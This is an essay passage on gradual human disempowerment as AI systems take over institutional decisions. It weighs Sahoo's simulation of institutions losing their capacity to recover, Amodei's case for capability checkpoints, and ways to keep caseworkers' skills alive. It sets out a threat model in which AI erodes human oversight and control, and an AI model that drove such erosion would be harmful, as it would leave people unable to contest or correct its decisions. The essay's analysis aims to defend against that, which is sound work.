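*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a simulation in which human institutions without safeguards lose the capacity to recover after 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to contest AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo chose the equations that produce these numbers, so they are not evidence of how long any real society has. His explanation of why the safeguards fail is more useful. Contesting a decision takes experts, money and official standing, and all of these may be gone by the time people need them.

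Even if he were right about the ending, ten or fifteen extra years would be worth a lot to the people living through them. They would also give institutions time to react. Australia took five years from the first legal warning about Robodebt to stop the practice. The reviewing insurers lose their majority in about the same time at a yearly factor of 1.5, but at 1.1 they keep it long enough for five four-year parliamentary terms.

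Delay also has drawbacks. A claimant who could have had her money in two days waits three months, and patients may wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped to find. Amodei accepts that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities as better operations, alignment research, understanding what happens inside models, and testing. All of these could make AI safer, but even a perfectly safe system could leave a county with nobody who knows how to decide a claim.

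To protect human influence, people would have to use the time gained through restraint to preserve abilities they would otherwise lose through disuse. Sahoo proposes budgets for long-term work that only a supermajority could change, and would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation even when AI could decide faster. He accepts that this would be wasteful, so a legislature would need to protect the money before cutting it became tempting.

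Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to show that it was safe before advancing it further. Before letting software refuse any claims, the county could similarly require its caseworkers to run the office without it for a week, and to repeat the exercise every year. If they couldn't keep up, the county would have to hire and train more people before delegating anything else.
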